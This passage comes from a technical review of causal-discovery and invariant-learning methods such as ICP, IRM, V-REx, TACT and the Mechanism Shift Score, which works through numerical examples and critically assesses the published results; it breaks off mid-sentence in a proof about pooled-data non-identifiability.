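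Their test on real data shows that the assumption can easily fail. They divided two years of bike rental records into five environments by month, and used domain knowledge to classify eight of the twelve features as causal. One of the eight was temperature, whose average differed by 6 to 9 °C between environments. Of the seven features that NSR ranked as most causal, between 68% and 75% were on the list of causes, depending on the variant of the method, compared with 67% for features chosen at random. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.69, and between 0.44 and 0.63 on a second dataset about wine. These results are weak evidence that NSR finds causes outside simulations that satisfy its assumptions.

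### Causal trimming

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation by Causal Trimming*, also assume that the causes keep the same distribution, but use stability in a different way. Their method, TACT, adjusts a trained classifier while it is in use, based on the unlabelled examples it receives. It relies on the classifier's representation of each example, a long list of numbers z from which the last layer computes the prediction. For each new example, TACT works as follows:

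1. Make many altered copies that preserve the causal content and vary the rest. For a microscope image of tissue, this could mean changing the colour of the stain.
2. Compute the representations of the original and the copies, and use principal component analysis to find the directions e_1, …, e_m in which they vary most.
3. Remove these directions from the original's representation: ẑ = z − Σ (z·e_i) e_i.
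4. Remove them also from the classifier's prototypes, the template representations of each class, and average the trimmed prototypes over the examples seen so far.
5. Predict the class whose averaged prototype has the largest dot product with ẑ.

Liu and colleagues assume that P(Y | causes) and P(causes) are the same in training and in use. The second assumption goes beyond what the argument from mechanisms supports, and would rule out a hospital where tumours are more common than in training. However, the trimming doesn't seem to depend on it much, because TACT finds the directions to remove by comparing copies of the same example rather than different hospitals. A change in how common tumours are would not directly affect those directions.

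TACT depends much more on the choice of alterations. Its users have to decide in advance that stain colour is not causal, and the method then removes whatever varies with it. So TACT applies what its users already believe about which features are causal, rather than discovering which ones are. Liu and colleagues name this need for prior knowledge as a limitation.

They tested TACT on five datasets:

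| Dataset | Measure | Without adaptation | With TACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birdcalls (bird species from recordings) | Macro F1 | 22.7 | 31.1 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue images) | Accuracy | 62.3 | 70.2 |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | Accuracy in the worst group | 55.4 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions of objects) | Accuracy | 41.8 | 43.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newer photographs of objects) | Accuracy | 63.0 | 63.3 |

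Macro F1 combines precision and recall and averages the result over classes. The largest gain was on CivilComments, where toxicity is correlated with mentions of certain demographic groups in the training data. The alterations added harmless sentences mentioning those groups, directly targeting the known spurious feature. The gain was tiny on ImageNet-V2, where nobody knew the source of the shift.

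These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Liu and colleagues used performance on the test data to choose the settings for all the methods they compared. The choice of alteration also mattered. Random colour changes reduced accuracy on ImageNet-V2 to 61.9%, below the unadapted model's. On Camelyon17, a general-purpose set of image alterations reached 79.7%, far better than the stain changes designed for that dataset. This makes it harder to attribute the gains to removing one known non-causal feature.

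The accompanying theory shows that trimming corrects a wrong prediction if the remaining directions favour the right class and the removed ones favoured the wrong class strongly enough to outweigh them. This is true whether or not the removed directions are causal, so the theory does not settle the matter either.

### Equal losses across environments

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) takes the loss as the quantity to stabilise. Its method, V-REx, trains one model on data with environment labels and minimises

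β × Var(R_1, …, R_m) + (R_1 + … + R_m)

where R_e is the model's average loss in environment e. If β is zero, this is ERM with equal weight on each environment. As β grows, the model has to perform equally well everywhere, even if this means performing worse in the easier environments.

Suppose the running example has two environments, with t = 1 in one and t = 4 in the other. ERM gives weights of about 0.71 on X1 and 0.29 on X2, with losses of 0.59 and 0.84. With a very large β, V-REx gives the causal predictor, X1, whose loss is 1 in both. So V-REx does worse than ERM in both training environments, but if t later rises to 100, its loss is still 1, while that of the ERM predictor is about 8.7.

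Whether equal losses lead to the causes depends on what differs between the environments. The paper analyses a model of the same form as the running example. A predictor aX1 + bX2 has the loss

(a + b − 1)² s + (1 − b)² u + b² t

where u is the noise variance of Y, which the running example otherwise keeps at 1. If only one of the three variances differs between environments, the losses are equal only if the term that contains it is zero:

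| What differs | Condition for equal losses | Best predictor that meets it (others at 1) |
|---|---|---|
| t, the noise of the effect | b = 0 | X1 |
| s, the variance of the cause | a + b = 1 | (X1 + X2)/2 |
| u, the noise of the target | b = 1 | X2 |

V-REx drops the effect only when t differs between environments. If s differs, V-REx keeps the effect and gives the stable predictor (X1 + X2)/2 discussed earlier. If u differs, V-REx drops the cause and keeps the effect. The slope of Y on X1 is still 1 in this case, but Y is harder to predict in some environments than in others, and V-REx cannot separate error due to unavoidable noise from error due to a bad model. In simulations with varying target noise, its estimated weights were far off, with an average squared error of about 19 in one variant, compared with 0.1 for invariant risk minimisation, which learns a representation with the same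 best predictor in every environment.

To guarantee that equal losses identify the causes, the paper therefore assumes that the features include all direct causes of Y, that interventions act only on the features, and that Y is equally noisy whatever the values of its causes. The first two assumptions are also premises of the minimax theorem. Under these assumptions, the paper proves that three different interventions on each feature are enough for linear models, where each intervention sets the feature to a fixed value.

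Two interventions may not be enough, as the running example shows. If an intervention sets X2 to the value x, the predictor X1 + bX2 has a loss of 1 + b²x². The loss is the same for x = 1 and x = −1, so comparing these two interventions does not show that the predictor uses X2, but adding a third, such as x = 2, does.

Ordinary shifts can also cancel out. If one environment has s = 1 and t = 4, and another has s = 4 and t = 1, the predictor X1 + X2/6 has a loss of 0.83 in both, lower than the causal predictor's 1. It would therefore have a better V-REx score for any β, although it uses an effect whose relation to the target is unstable. Adding an environment with s = t = 1, where its loss is 0.75, would reveal that its loss varies. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves a similar result for a classification model. If there are no more environments than dimensions of non-invariant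 features, under the paper's conditions some predictor that uses those features has a better V-REx score than the best invariant predictor, however large the penalty.

The experiments with V-REx also gave mixed results. In Colored MNIST, an artificial task with coloured handwritten digits, colour predicts the label well in training, but the correlation reverses in the test data. V-REx reached 69% test accuracy and ERM 17%, although some of the reported results used settings tuned on the test data. On four standard benchmarks, with settings chosen without the test data, V-REx and ERM were within one percentage point of each other. In another experiment, the task was to predict whether a company's value would rise, with each year of company accounts as an environment. V-REx averaged 55.5% accuracy and ERM 54.6%, but the difference was not significant.

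### Choosing features by the variance of the loss

The criterion V-REx uses to train a model can also select a subset of features. *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores each subset by its average loss across environments plus λ times the variance of that loss. With p features there are 2^p subsets, too many to test one by one, so the paper uses a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to turn random noise into realistic examples. Here each example is a list of selection weights between 0 and 1, one for each feature.

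The procedure first collects plausible subsets of features from simpler selection methods and trains the diffusion model on them. It also fits a small predictor in each environment. Then it starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them towards subsets that are plausible under the diffusion model and score well, adding some noise at each step. After many runs, it selects the features that most often ranked highest. Invariant causal prediction, which tests whether a set of features has a stable relation to the target, influences which subsets the diffusion model is trained on, but cannot exclude any feature.

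Malarkkan and colleagues compared the method with seven others on 12 datasets, and it predicted best on all of them. On credit card data, for example, its macro F1 was 0.762, compared with 0.748 for the runner-up. They created the environments themselves by splitting the data by an attribute or transforming groups of features. The comparison shows that the selected features predict well under shifts of this kind, but it does not test whether they are causes.

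Malarkkan and colleagues also fit a separate predictor in each environment, whereas V-REx evaluates one predictor in all of them, and this difference weakens the link to causes. In the running example with s = 1 and s = 4, predictors based on X1 have a loss of 1 in both environments, and those based on X2 have losses of 2/3 and 5/6. If the method could select only one feature, it would choose the effect, X2, unless λ was above 36.

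Fitting a separate predictor in each environment can hide even a complete reversal in how X relates to Y. Suppose that Y = X + noise in one environment and Y = −X + noise in another, with the same variances in both. Each predictor learns the right sign for its own environment, so the losses are equal and X looks perfectly stable. V-REx with a large β would give X a weight of zero, because no single non-zero slope gives the same loss in both environments.

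## Finding causal structure when environments are labelled

If every data point has an environment label, one can estimate P(Y|X) separately in each environment and compare the estimates. A minimal-shift criterion can then use the relation between features and target directly, instead of relying on P(X) or the loss. How well this works depends on what differs between the environments and on whether the goal is to find the causes of one target, a stable predictor or the whole causal graph.

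### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, looks for the direct causes of a single target. As Wu, Yin and colleagues describe it in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025), ICP does the following:

1. For every subset of the features, test whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all environments.
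2. Keep the subsets that the test does not reject at a chosen significance level, such as 5%.
3. Report the features that belong to every subset kept.

The last step provides the guarantee. If nothing changes the mechanism of Y, Haavelmo's result implies that the full set of direct causes is stable, so a 5% test wrongly rejects it at most 5% of the time. Whenever the test keeps this set, the intersection contains only direct causes, so with probability at least 95%, every feature ICP reports is a direct cause. The guarantee holds even if the environments are identical, but ICP then reports nothing.

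In the running example, X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, and their noise variances are s, u and t. With unlimited data, ICP gives these results:

| What differs between environments | Subsets that pass | ICP reports |
|---|---|---|
| s, the variance of the cause | {X1} and {X1, X2} | X1 |
| t, the noise of the effect | the empty set and {X1} | nothing |
| both s and t | {X1} | X1 |
| u, the noise of the target | none | nothing |

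When only s differs, the intersection drops X2, even though X1 and X2 together give a stable and more accurate prediction. When only t differs, Y has the same distribution everywhere, so the empty set passes. A change in how disease causes weight loss is no evidence that smoke causes disease. When u differs, the target's mechanism has changed and every subset fails, so the user can at least tell that the assumption is wrong.

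ICP is overly cautious, and Wu and colleagues note that the intersection is often empty. Suppose a dataset records both cigarettes smoked per day and packs bought per week, which are almost interchangeable. One subset may pass the test with only the first feature and another with only the second, in which case the intersection contains neither. The number of subsets is also a problem, since 20 features have more than a million.

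### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP chooses among the measured features, which is of little use for photographs, where no single pixel is a cause. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, instead learns a representation Φ of the input together with a predictor w that uses it. The ideal version minimises

R_1(w∘Φ) + … + R_m(w∘Φ)

where R_e is the average loss in environment e, subject to the constraint that w is the best predictor on top of Φ in every environment. A representation of cow pictures that includes the grass violates this constraint if the best weight on grass differs between countries.

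The constraint is hard to enforce because it contains a separate optimisation problem for each environment. In practice, IRM fixes w at 1 and adds a penalty to each environment's loss:

R_e(Φ) + λ × (the derivative of R_e(w × Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The derivative is zero when slightly rescaling the predictor's output cannot reduce its loss. With a large λ, the predictor has to be well calibrated in this sense in every environment.

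IRM chooses the most accurate predictor that meets the constraint, which may use effects of the target. If only s differs in the running example, IRM chooses (X1 + X2)/2, whereas ICP reports X1 alone. IRM requires only the best predictor to be the same in every environment, not the whole distribution of Y, so it still chooses X1 if u differs, whereas ICP rejects every subset.

Too few environments can lead IRM astray, as with V-REx. Take the same pair of environments as before, one with s = 1 and t = 4 and the other with s = 4 and t = 1. A predictor aX1 + bX2 has no penalty in an environment if

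(a + b)(1 − a − b)s + b = b²(1 + t)

The causal predictor X1 satisfies this equation in both environments, but so does the weighted sum 0.86 × X1 + 0.17 × X2 (weights rounded). The sum's losses are 0.81 and 0.73, compared with 1 for X1, so it has a lower IRM objective than X1 for every λ. If t later rises to 100, the sum's loss is about 3.5. Again, a third environment with s = t = 1 would rule it out. ICP finds X1 from the first two environments because it tests the whole distribution of Y given each subset, rather than searching for a weighted sum that satisfies one equation per environment.

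*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* shows that, in a linear model, IRM can fail when there are no more environments than dimensions of non-invariant features, the same condition under which V-REx can fail. With nonlinear representations, a predictor can almost satisfy IRM's constraint in training and still behave like an ERM predictor on data that differ enough from the training data, which is when invariance matters most.

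### Counting changed mechanisms

Perry and colleagues point out that running ICP on each variable in turn cannot recover the whole causal graph. ICP assumes that the target's mechanism does not change across environments, so making every variable a target means assuming that no mechanism changes, which leaves no differences to learn from.

Their alternative, the Mechanism Shift Score, allows any mechanism to change and counts the changes. For a candidate graph G, the score is

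MSS(G) = the number of pairs of environments (e, e′) and variables Vj for which P_e(Vj | parents of Vj in G) ≠ P_e′(Vj | parents of Vj in G)

The method starts from the Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that can't be distinguished using a single distribution, and keeps the graph with the lowest score. The true graph never scores higher than the others. If the mechanism of Vj changes, the distribution of Vj changes whatever other variables one conditions on, unless two effects cancel exactly. So every change counted in the true graph is also counted in the other graphs, which may have additional changes.

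Suppose X causes Y. If only one of P(X) and P(Y|X) changes between two environments, P(Y) and P(X|Y) generally both change, so counting the changes reveals the causal direction: there is one in the true direction and two in the reverse. If both or neither of the true mechanisms change, the count is the same in both directions (two or zero), and the comparison doesn't reveal which is correct.

Suppose each of the two mechanisms changes independently with probability p. A comparison is informative when exactly one of them changes, which has probability 2p(1 − p). This is 0.18 both at p = 0.1, where 81% of comparisons show no change, and at p = 0.9, where 81% show a change in both mechanisms. It peaks at 0.5 when p = 0.5. So rare changes are no more useful than frequent ones, and the method needs only some comparisons in which one mechanism changes without the other.

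One informative comparison is enough, since the others are ties. At p = 0.1, ten separate pairs of environments have an 86% chance of including one. Perry and colleagues prove that, for any number of variables, the probability of recovering the true graph approaches 1 as the number of environments grows, provided that each mechanism's probability of changing stays away from both 0 and 1. Their lower bound is conservative. For two variables, it guarantees a 95% chance of success with 80 environments at p = 0.1 and 26 at p = 0.5, whereas the direct calculation requires 32 and 10.

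In the running example, three graphs imply the same conditional independences. Comparing two environments gives these scores:

| Mechanisms that differ | X1 → Y → X2 (true) | X1 ← Y → X2 | X1 ← Y ← X2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| X2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X1 and Y | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| all three | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A change in the target's mechanism makes ICP fail, but it identifies the whole graph here. A change in the mechanism of X2 alone shows that Y causes X2 but doesn't determine whether X1 causes Y or Y causes X1, so ICP returned nothing in that case.

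Perry and colleagues compare environments two at a time to avoid a problem with an older approach, which treats the environment label as an extra variable and tests all environments at once. As environments accumulate, each mechanism will have changed somewhere, so the older test eventually detects a change in every mechanism. In simulations with six variables and a perfect test for changes, the pairwise score recovered the whole graph once there were enough environments, while the older approach identified only the equivalence class.

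Every mechanism probably differs at least slightly between two hospitals, so a perfect test would produce only ties. A weaker test that detects only large differences may find the right graph. The score therefore depends partly on the sample size, and collecting more data could in principle make it less informative. The score also depends on the choice of test. In simulations with nonlinear relations, a test designed for linear Gaussian data did noticeably worse than more flexible ones.

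The method also assumes that any hidden confounder is constant within an environment. Air quality in a town might satisfy this if everyone there breathes the same air, but occupation would not, because it differs between patients of the same hospital.

### Independent changes instead of sparse ones

Frequent changes can be as informative as rare ones, so sparsity is not essential. In *Learning Causal Models under Independent Changes*, Mameche, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken instead assume that the mechanisms of different variables change independently of each other. For each variable, their method, LINC, groups the environments in which the same function links the variable to its causes. It then looks for the graph and groupings that give the shortest description of all the data.

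A description has to include both the functions and the errors they leave. Having too few functions makes the description longer because the errors are large, and so does having too many, because each function adds to the length. LINC models each function as a Gaussian process, a flexible type of regression whose complexity has a simple formula. Its score is the sum of how badly the functions fit and how complex they are.

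In the paper's example, X causes Y and Y causes Z in each of five environments. The mechanisms of X and Z are different in every environment, while Y's mechanism is the same in the first four and changes in the fifth. These changes are far from sparse, since any two environments differ in at least two of the three mechanisms. Even so, two functions are enough to describe Y in terms of its cause, while describing it in terms of its effect takes five, none of which separates signal from noise as cleanly.

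Counting changes also gives the right direction between X and Y here. P(X) differs in all ten pairs of the five environments, and P(Y|X) differs in the four pairs that include the fifth environment, for a total of 14 changes. In the reverse direction, P(Y) and P(X|Y) generally both differ in every pair, for a total of 20. LINC's advantage is that it uses a single score instead of many separate hypothesis tests, each of which may miss a change.

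Mameche and colleagues prove that LINC identifies the true graph as the number of environments goes to infinity, if changes are independent, there are no hidden confounders and the noise is additive. They also give a guarantee for a finite number of environments. It requires a fixed set of possible functions for each variable and at least −2 ln(q)/q² environments, where q is the probability of the rarest function. This is about 6 environments if q is 0.5 and about 460 if q is 0.1.

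Separate mechanisms can still change together. A wealthy town may have both fewer smokers and doctors who diagnose cancer earlier. Neither causes the other, but both differ when we compare a rich town with a poor one. Suppose each of two mechanisms changes in 10% of comparisons. If the changes are independent, 18% of comparisons are informative. If both change together in 8% of comparisons, only 4% are informative, and if they always change together, none are.

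### Fixed functions and shifting noise

Counting fails completely if every mechanism changes in every environment. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proves that the graph can still be identifiable if each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise, the functions are the same in every environment, and only the variances of the noise terms differ. One base environment and two auxiliary ones are then enough, however many variables there are.

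Montagna uses "mechanism" for the function, so all mechanisms are invariant in this setting. The Mechanism Shift Score instead treats a mechanism as a conditional distribution, which changes whenever the noise distribution does.

The first two variables of the running example show why it helps to assume that functions are fixed across environments. Let s and u, the noise variances of X1 and Y, both be 1 in the base environment, and let s be 4 and u be 2 in another. Whichever variable we treat as the cause, its distribution changes and so does the conditional distribution of the other variable given it, so the Mechanism Shift Score is two for both directions. But the slope of Y on X1 is 1 in both environments, while the slope of X1 on Y rises from 1/2 to 2/3. So if functions are fixed, Y cannot be the cause.

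This linear model needs only one auxiliary environment. Nonlinear models need another environment because the log density of the data contains an unknown term for how the functions stretch or compress the space of noise values. The functions are fixed, so this term is the same in every environment, and subtracting the base environment's log density from each auxiliary environment's log density removes it.

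Two differences remain, and these depend on the environment only through the noise. The second derivatives of these differences, taken where every noise term equals its mean, form the matrices JᵀΩ1J and JᵀΩ2J. J contains the derivatives of the noise terms with respect to the observed variables, and its zeros show which variables do not directly cause which others. Ω1 and Ω2 are diagonal because the noise terms are independent. Multiplying the inverse of the first matrix by the second gives J⁻¹Ω1⁻¹Ω2J, whose eigenvectors determine J up to the scale and order of its rows. The absence of cycles then fixes the order.

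The proof requires Gaussian noise, no hidden confounders and an invertible relation between noise and data. Both auxiliary environments must also change the variance of every noise term, and the pattern of changes must differ between variables. For example, if s and u both doubled, the slope of X1 on Y would stay at 1/2 and nothing would distinguish the two directions.

In simulations with two variables and 2,000 observations per environment, Montagna's method made few errors with three environments, and using six or nine did not noticeably help. It recovered the causal order of up to 50 variables when relations were linear. It scaled poorly when they were nonlinear, and those experiments used at most five variables.

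Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, remove the assumption of Gaussian noise. If a variable causes none of the others, the derivatives of the two log-density differences with respect to it share a factor that depends on its function. Dividing one derivative by the other cancels this factor and leaves a ratio that depends only on the variable's own noise. The ratio is therefore independent of all the other variables, which is generally not true for a variable that has effects. The method finds a variable with this property, puts it last in the causal order, removes it and repeats.

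The simulations used three environments of 3,000 observations each. The error in the estimated order, where 0 is perfect, was about 0.1 for 3 variables and 0.3 for 20. Four established methods that use a single distribution did no better than a random order. These results support the theorem, but only on data generated with fixed functions.

Under sparse shift, some conditional distributions stay the same and the rest may change in any way. A hospital could introduce a drug that alters how disease causes weight loss, as long as other mechanisms did not change. Assuming fixed functions instead rules out such a drug, but requires every variable to become more or less noisy at once. This stronger restriction on the type of change reduces the number of environments needed to three. Montagna and Locatello show that the data can reveal when some noise terms have not shifted, but leave open how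 much of the graph is identifiable in that case.

The Californian class-size reform shows how the assumption of fixed functions can fail. Teacher quality could count as part of the noise in test scores, and its distribution could differ in another state without violating the assumption. But in California the smaller classes caused the shortage of qualified teachers, so the noise depended on the cause, which both theorems exclude.

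Methods for detecting changes can also have trouble with this type of shift. Xia, Cui and colleagues, in *Identifying Causal Mechanism Shifts Under Additive Models with Arbitrary Noise*, look for variables whose mechanisms differ between labelled datasets, such as genes at different stages of ovarian cancer, without first estimating each dataset's graph. Their main theorem excludes functions that are identical across environments, so it does not guarantee that the method would detect a change in noise alone.

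### When a third environment removes an answer

ICP gives a single answer even when the data support several. Wu and colleagues propose Bayesian Invariant Prediction, which assigns a probability to every subset of features instead. For a subset S, this probability is proportional to

the prior probability of S × the product over all data points of g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S)

where p_e is the relation between S and the target fitted in environment e alone, and g is a single relation fitted to all environments together. If S is stable, the separate fits are hardly better than the joint one and the ratios are close to 1. If the relation changes, g fits worse than the separate relations, and the probability of S shrinks with every additional data point.

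One of their simulations has a target y, its cause x1 and its effect x2, with 200 data points in each of three environments. The mean of x1 is 0 in the first environment, 2 in the second and 5 in the third. In every environment, y is x1 + 0.5 plus noise. In the first two environments, x2 is y + 0.1 plus noise, but in the third it is x1 + y + 0.1 plus noise. All noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.1.

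With the first two environments, the probability splits between {x1} and {x1, x2}. Both sets are stable, since the best prediction from the two features is (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.2 in both environments. In the third environment, the best prediction is x2/2 + 0.2, so {x1, x2} is no longer stable and nearly all the probability moves to {x1}.

In another simulation, both features are causes, and the target is x1 + x2 + 0.1 plus noise. The distribution of x2 is the same in the first two environments, so {x1} still appears stable without x2, and the probability is again divided between {x1} and {x1, x2}. In the third environment, the mean of x2 falls from 0.5 to −0.5, which makes {x1} unstable, so {x1, x2} is preferred. The first two environments therefore leave the same two candidates whether x2 is an effect or a cause, and more data from them would not show which it is. With only those environments,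 the intersection rule of ICP would report just x1 in both simulations, which is correct but incomplete in the second.

Wu and colleagues prove that, if only one subset is stable, the combined probability of all the others falls exponentially in n × E × μ, where n is the number of data points per environment, E is the number of environments, and μ measures how much the most stable wrong subset's relation to the target varies between environments. If another subset is also perfectly stable, μ is zero and the two can't be distinguished by adding more data.

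This posterior concerns stability, and Wu and colleagues say that they use the invariance assumption "without appealing to causality". In *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026) aim more directly to find what determines the target. In their model, each feature either helps to determine the target, with one coefficient shared by all environments, or is partly determined by the target, with a separate coefficient for each environment. They then use the data to infer which of these roles explains the feature better.

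Zhang and colleagues also give two conditions under which the right set is identifiable. Leaving out a cause must make the relation to the target vary between environments, and adding an effect must do the same. In the running example, the first condition requires s to differ between environments and the second requires t to. When both differ, only {X1} is stable, as with ICP. Their model is linear and Gaussian with mutually independent causes, so real data will often fit it only approximately.

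### Environment diversity and the cost of recovery

Ni distinguishes what the data can identify from how to compute it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study both questions for data with labelled environments in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. They consider d features, or combinations of features, of which k have a fixed relation to the target and the rest are spurious.

Their diversity measure, γ, describes how differently the spurious features behave across environments. For given values of the stable features, each spurious feature has a mean in each environment. γ is the root mean square, over the stable features, of the largest difference between environments in any spurious feature's mean. If weight loss in the running example is 1 × severity plus noise in one hospital and 1.5 × severity plus noise in another, with s = 1 in both, then γ is 0.5.

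γ compares only means, so it misses some useful differences. If t changes in the running example, the mean of X2 given X1 stays the same, so γ is zero even though the relation between X2 and the target has changed.

For the case where environments change how the target affects the spurious features, Zhou and colleagues derive a critical sample size per environment:

n* = constant × k(d − k) / (E × γ²)

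With fewer than n*/2 data points per environment, no method can avoid a substantial error in the worst case. With more than 2n*, some method's squared error shrinks in proportion to k(d − k)/(n × E × γ²). Halving γ quadruples the data required, but the total across all environments, n* × E, does not depend on the number of environments. So data from a few very different hospitals can be more useful than data from many similar ones. If 4 of 200 features are stable, about twelve times as much data is needed as when 4 of 20 are.

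However, the formula requires the environments to differ in every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 of them. With 20 features, 4 of them stable, this means 17 environments. The paper's simulations usually have the same numbers of features but only four environments, so they do not test the formula under its stated conditions. Their results still agree with it qualitatively. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of correctly selected features from 20%, the rate expected from random selection, to 100%. Using ten times as much data raised it from 70% to 100%.

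Zhou and colleagues also compared ERM and IRM on three image datasets with known spurious correlations. The figures are accuracies in the worst-performing group:

| Dataset | ERM, low → high diversity | IRM, low → high diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (digits) | 54% → 76% | 61% → 84% |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 76% → 89% | 82% → 90% |
| Waterbirds (bird type) | 68% → 84% | 74% → 86% |

This is weak evidence that diversity makes invariant learning work. In Colored MNIST, low diversity means that γ is zero, which leaves no difference between the environments to learn from, so IRM's 7-point advantage in that setting can't come from comparing them. In CelebA and Waterbirds, the high-diversity setting removes the spurious correlation the environments shared, which would help any method. It helped ERM more than IRM, and IRM's advantage shrank from 6 points to 1 or 2.

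Zhou and colleagues suggest checking diversity in advance by measuring how much each feature's correlation with the target varies between environments. This can also mislead when the causes shift. If s rises from 1 to 4 in the running example, the correlation of Y with X1 rises from 0.71 to 0.89, and with X2 from 0.82 to 0.91, so the cause, X1, looks less stable than the effect, X2. They avoid this problem in their theory by assuming that the stable features have the same distribution in every environment.

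Even when environments are sufficiently diverse, there may be no practical algorithm for finding the answer. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that finding an exactly invariant set is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. Zhou and colleagues show that the problem can also be hard on average for a particular kind of dataset. With as few as two environments, they construct datasets that have a single stable direction. An exhaustive search can find this direction from a moderate amount of data, but no efficient algorithm can if a certain assumption is true.

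The assumption is that in some prediction problems, the target depends on a hidden combination of a few features that no efficient algorithm can find. Zhou and colleagues motivate this with the well-known conjecture that it is hard to find a small group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random network, but they do not derive the assumption from it. They add to each such problem one spurious feature whose relation to the target differs between environments. The difficulty therefore comes from finding the predictive combination, which would be just as hard in a single environment without any spurious feature. The theorem shows that environment labels do not remove this difficulty, but it does not show that separating stable from spurious features is hard in itself.

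In simulations small enough to check every subset, exhaustive search needed up to 27 times less data than the best efficient method to reach the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also list conditions under which efficient methods can match exhaustive search. One is that stable and spurious features are uncorrelated within each environment, so each feature can be tested separately. But effects of the target are normally correlated with its causes, so this condition excludes most anti-causal features.

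## What is lost when environment labels are missing

Pooled data contain only an average of the environments they come from, and very different pairs of environments can have the same average. *ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) shows that the causes of a target therefore cannot in general be identified from pooled data, however large the sample.

### Two causal stories for one table

The example has a binary target Y, two binary features X1 and X2, and two environments that each contribute half of the data. In the pooled data, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both features equal Y with probability 0.6375, only X1 equals Y with probability 0.1125, only X2 with probability 0.2125, and neither with probability 0.0375.

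Suppose first that X1 causes Y. X1 is a fair coin flip, and Y equals X1 with probability 0.75 in both environments. X2 is an effect of Y and equals Y with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2.

Suppose instead that X2 causes Y. X2 is the fair coin flip, and Y equals X2 with probability 0.85 in both environments. X1 is the effect and equals Y with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2.

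In both stories, whether X1 matches Y is independent of whether X2 does, so each probability is a product:

| | Both equal Y | Only X1 | Only X2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 causes Y, environment 1 | 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.600 | 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.150 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.200 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.050 |
| X1 causes Y, environment 2 | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 |
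| **Average** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |
| X2 causes Y, environment 1 | 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.680 | 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.120 | 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.170 | 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.030 |
| X2 causes Y, environment 2 | 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 | 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105 | 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255 | 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045 |
| **Average** | **0.6375** | **0.1125** | **0.2125** | **0.0375** |

A method given only the pooled data has to treat the two stories alike, so it cannot be right about both. If X1 is the cause, a model that relies on X2 instead is 85% accurate on the pooled data but only 10% accurate in a new environment where X2 equals Y 10% of the time. Colored MNIST follows the first story, with the digit's shape as X1 and its colour as X2. Lin and colleagues built a variant that follows the second story, and every method they tested that doesn't use environment labels did badly on at least one of the two datasets.

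With labels, the stories are easy to tell apart, because in one story X1 matches Y at the same rate in every environment, and in the other X2 does. Lin and colleagues note that invariant risk minimisation picks the right feature in both cases. But the labelled data don't prove that the stable feature is a cause. If Y were the coin flip and X1 an effect that equals it with probability 0.75 in every environment, the data would look the same as in the first story. Invariant causal prediction would return no features in either story, because only the effect's mechanism changes.

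### The explanation with the least shift

A minimal-shift criterion can't be used to choose between the two stories, because in both, one mechanism changes and the rate at which the spurious feature matches the target shifts by 0.1.

Another measure of shift might decide between X1 and X2. For example, the KL divergence between the two environments is 0.037 if X1 is the cause and 0.028 if X2 is, which favours X2. But this comparison depends on rates that the pooled data do not determine. If X1 is the cause, X2 could match Y at any two rates, one per environment, that average 0.85. With rates of 0.84 and 0.86, the divergence would be only 0.0015, which would favour X1.

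The same arithmetic leads to a more general objection, which Lin and colleagues do not raise. The two rates could also both be 0.85, in which case nothing shifts. An explanation without any shift is possible for every pooled dataset, so it is always the one with the least shift. Shuffling the rows makes each one a random draw from the mixed distribution, and a single environment with that distribution would produce the same data.

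This explanation gives no information about causes, because with only one environment the Mechanism Shift Score is zero for every graph. The score therefore cannot distinguish between the three equivalent graphs of the running example, which all fit the table equally well.

Requiring at least two different environments would rule out this answer, but the data do not determine which rows belong to which environment. Suppose X2 equals Y in 8,500 of 10,000 rows. If we randomly assign 4,000 of these rows to environment 1 and 4,500 to environment 2, and split the other 1,500 into 1,000 and 500, we reproduce the story in which X1 is the cause. X1 equals Y in 7,500 of the same 10,000 rows. If we instead split those into 4,000 and 3,500, and the remaining 2,500 into 1,000 and 1,500, we reproduce the story in which X2 is the cause.

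### The general theorem

Theorem 1 of Lin and colleagues extends the example to other distributions. Let Xv be the direct causes of Y, which they call the invariant features, and let Xs be the spurious features. The theorem states that, as long as P(Xs, Y) is not zero, there is another division of the features into X′v and X′s such that:

- X′v differs from Xv and includes at least one feature from Xs
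- a causal model in which X′v causes Y produces exactly the same pooled distribution P(X, Y).

The proof swaps the roles of the features. If there is only one cause, the new model treats Xs as the cause and builds the data in three steps:

1. Draw Xs from its pooled distribution.
2. Draw a random number η between 0 and 1, and set Y to the value below which a share η of the distribution P(Y | Xs) lies.
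3. Draw Xv from P(Xv | Y, Xs) in the same way, using a new random number.

In the example, if X2 is 1, the second step sets Y to 0 when η is at most 0.15 and to 1 otherwise. The result has the right distribution because

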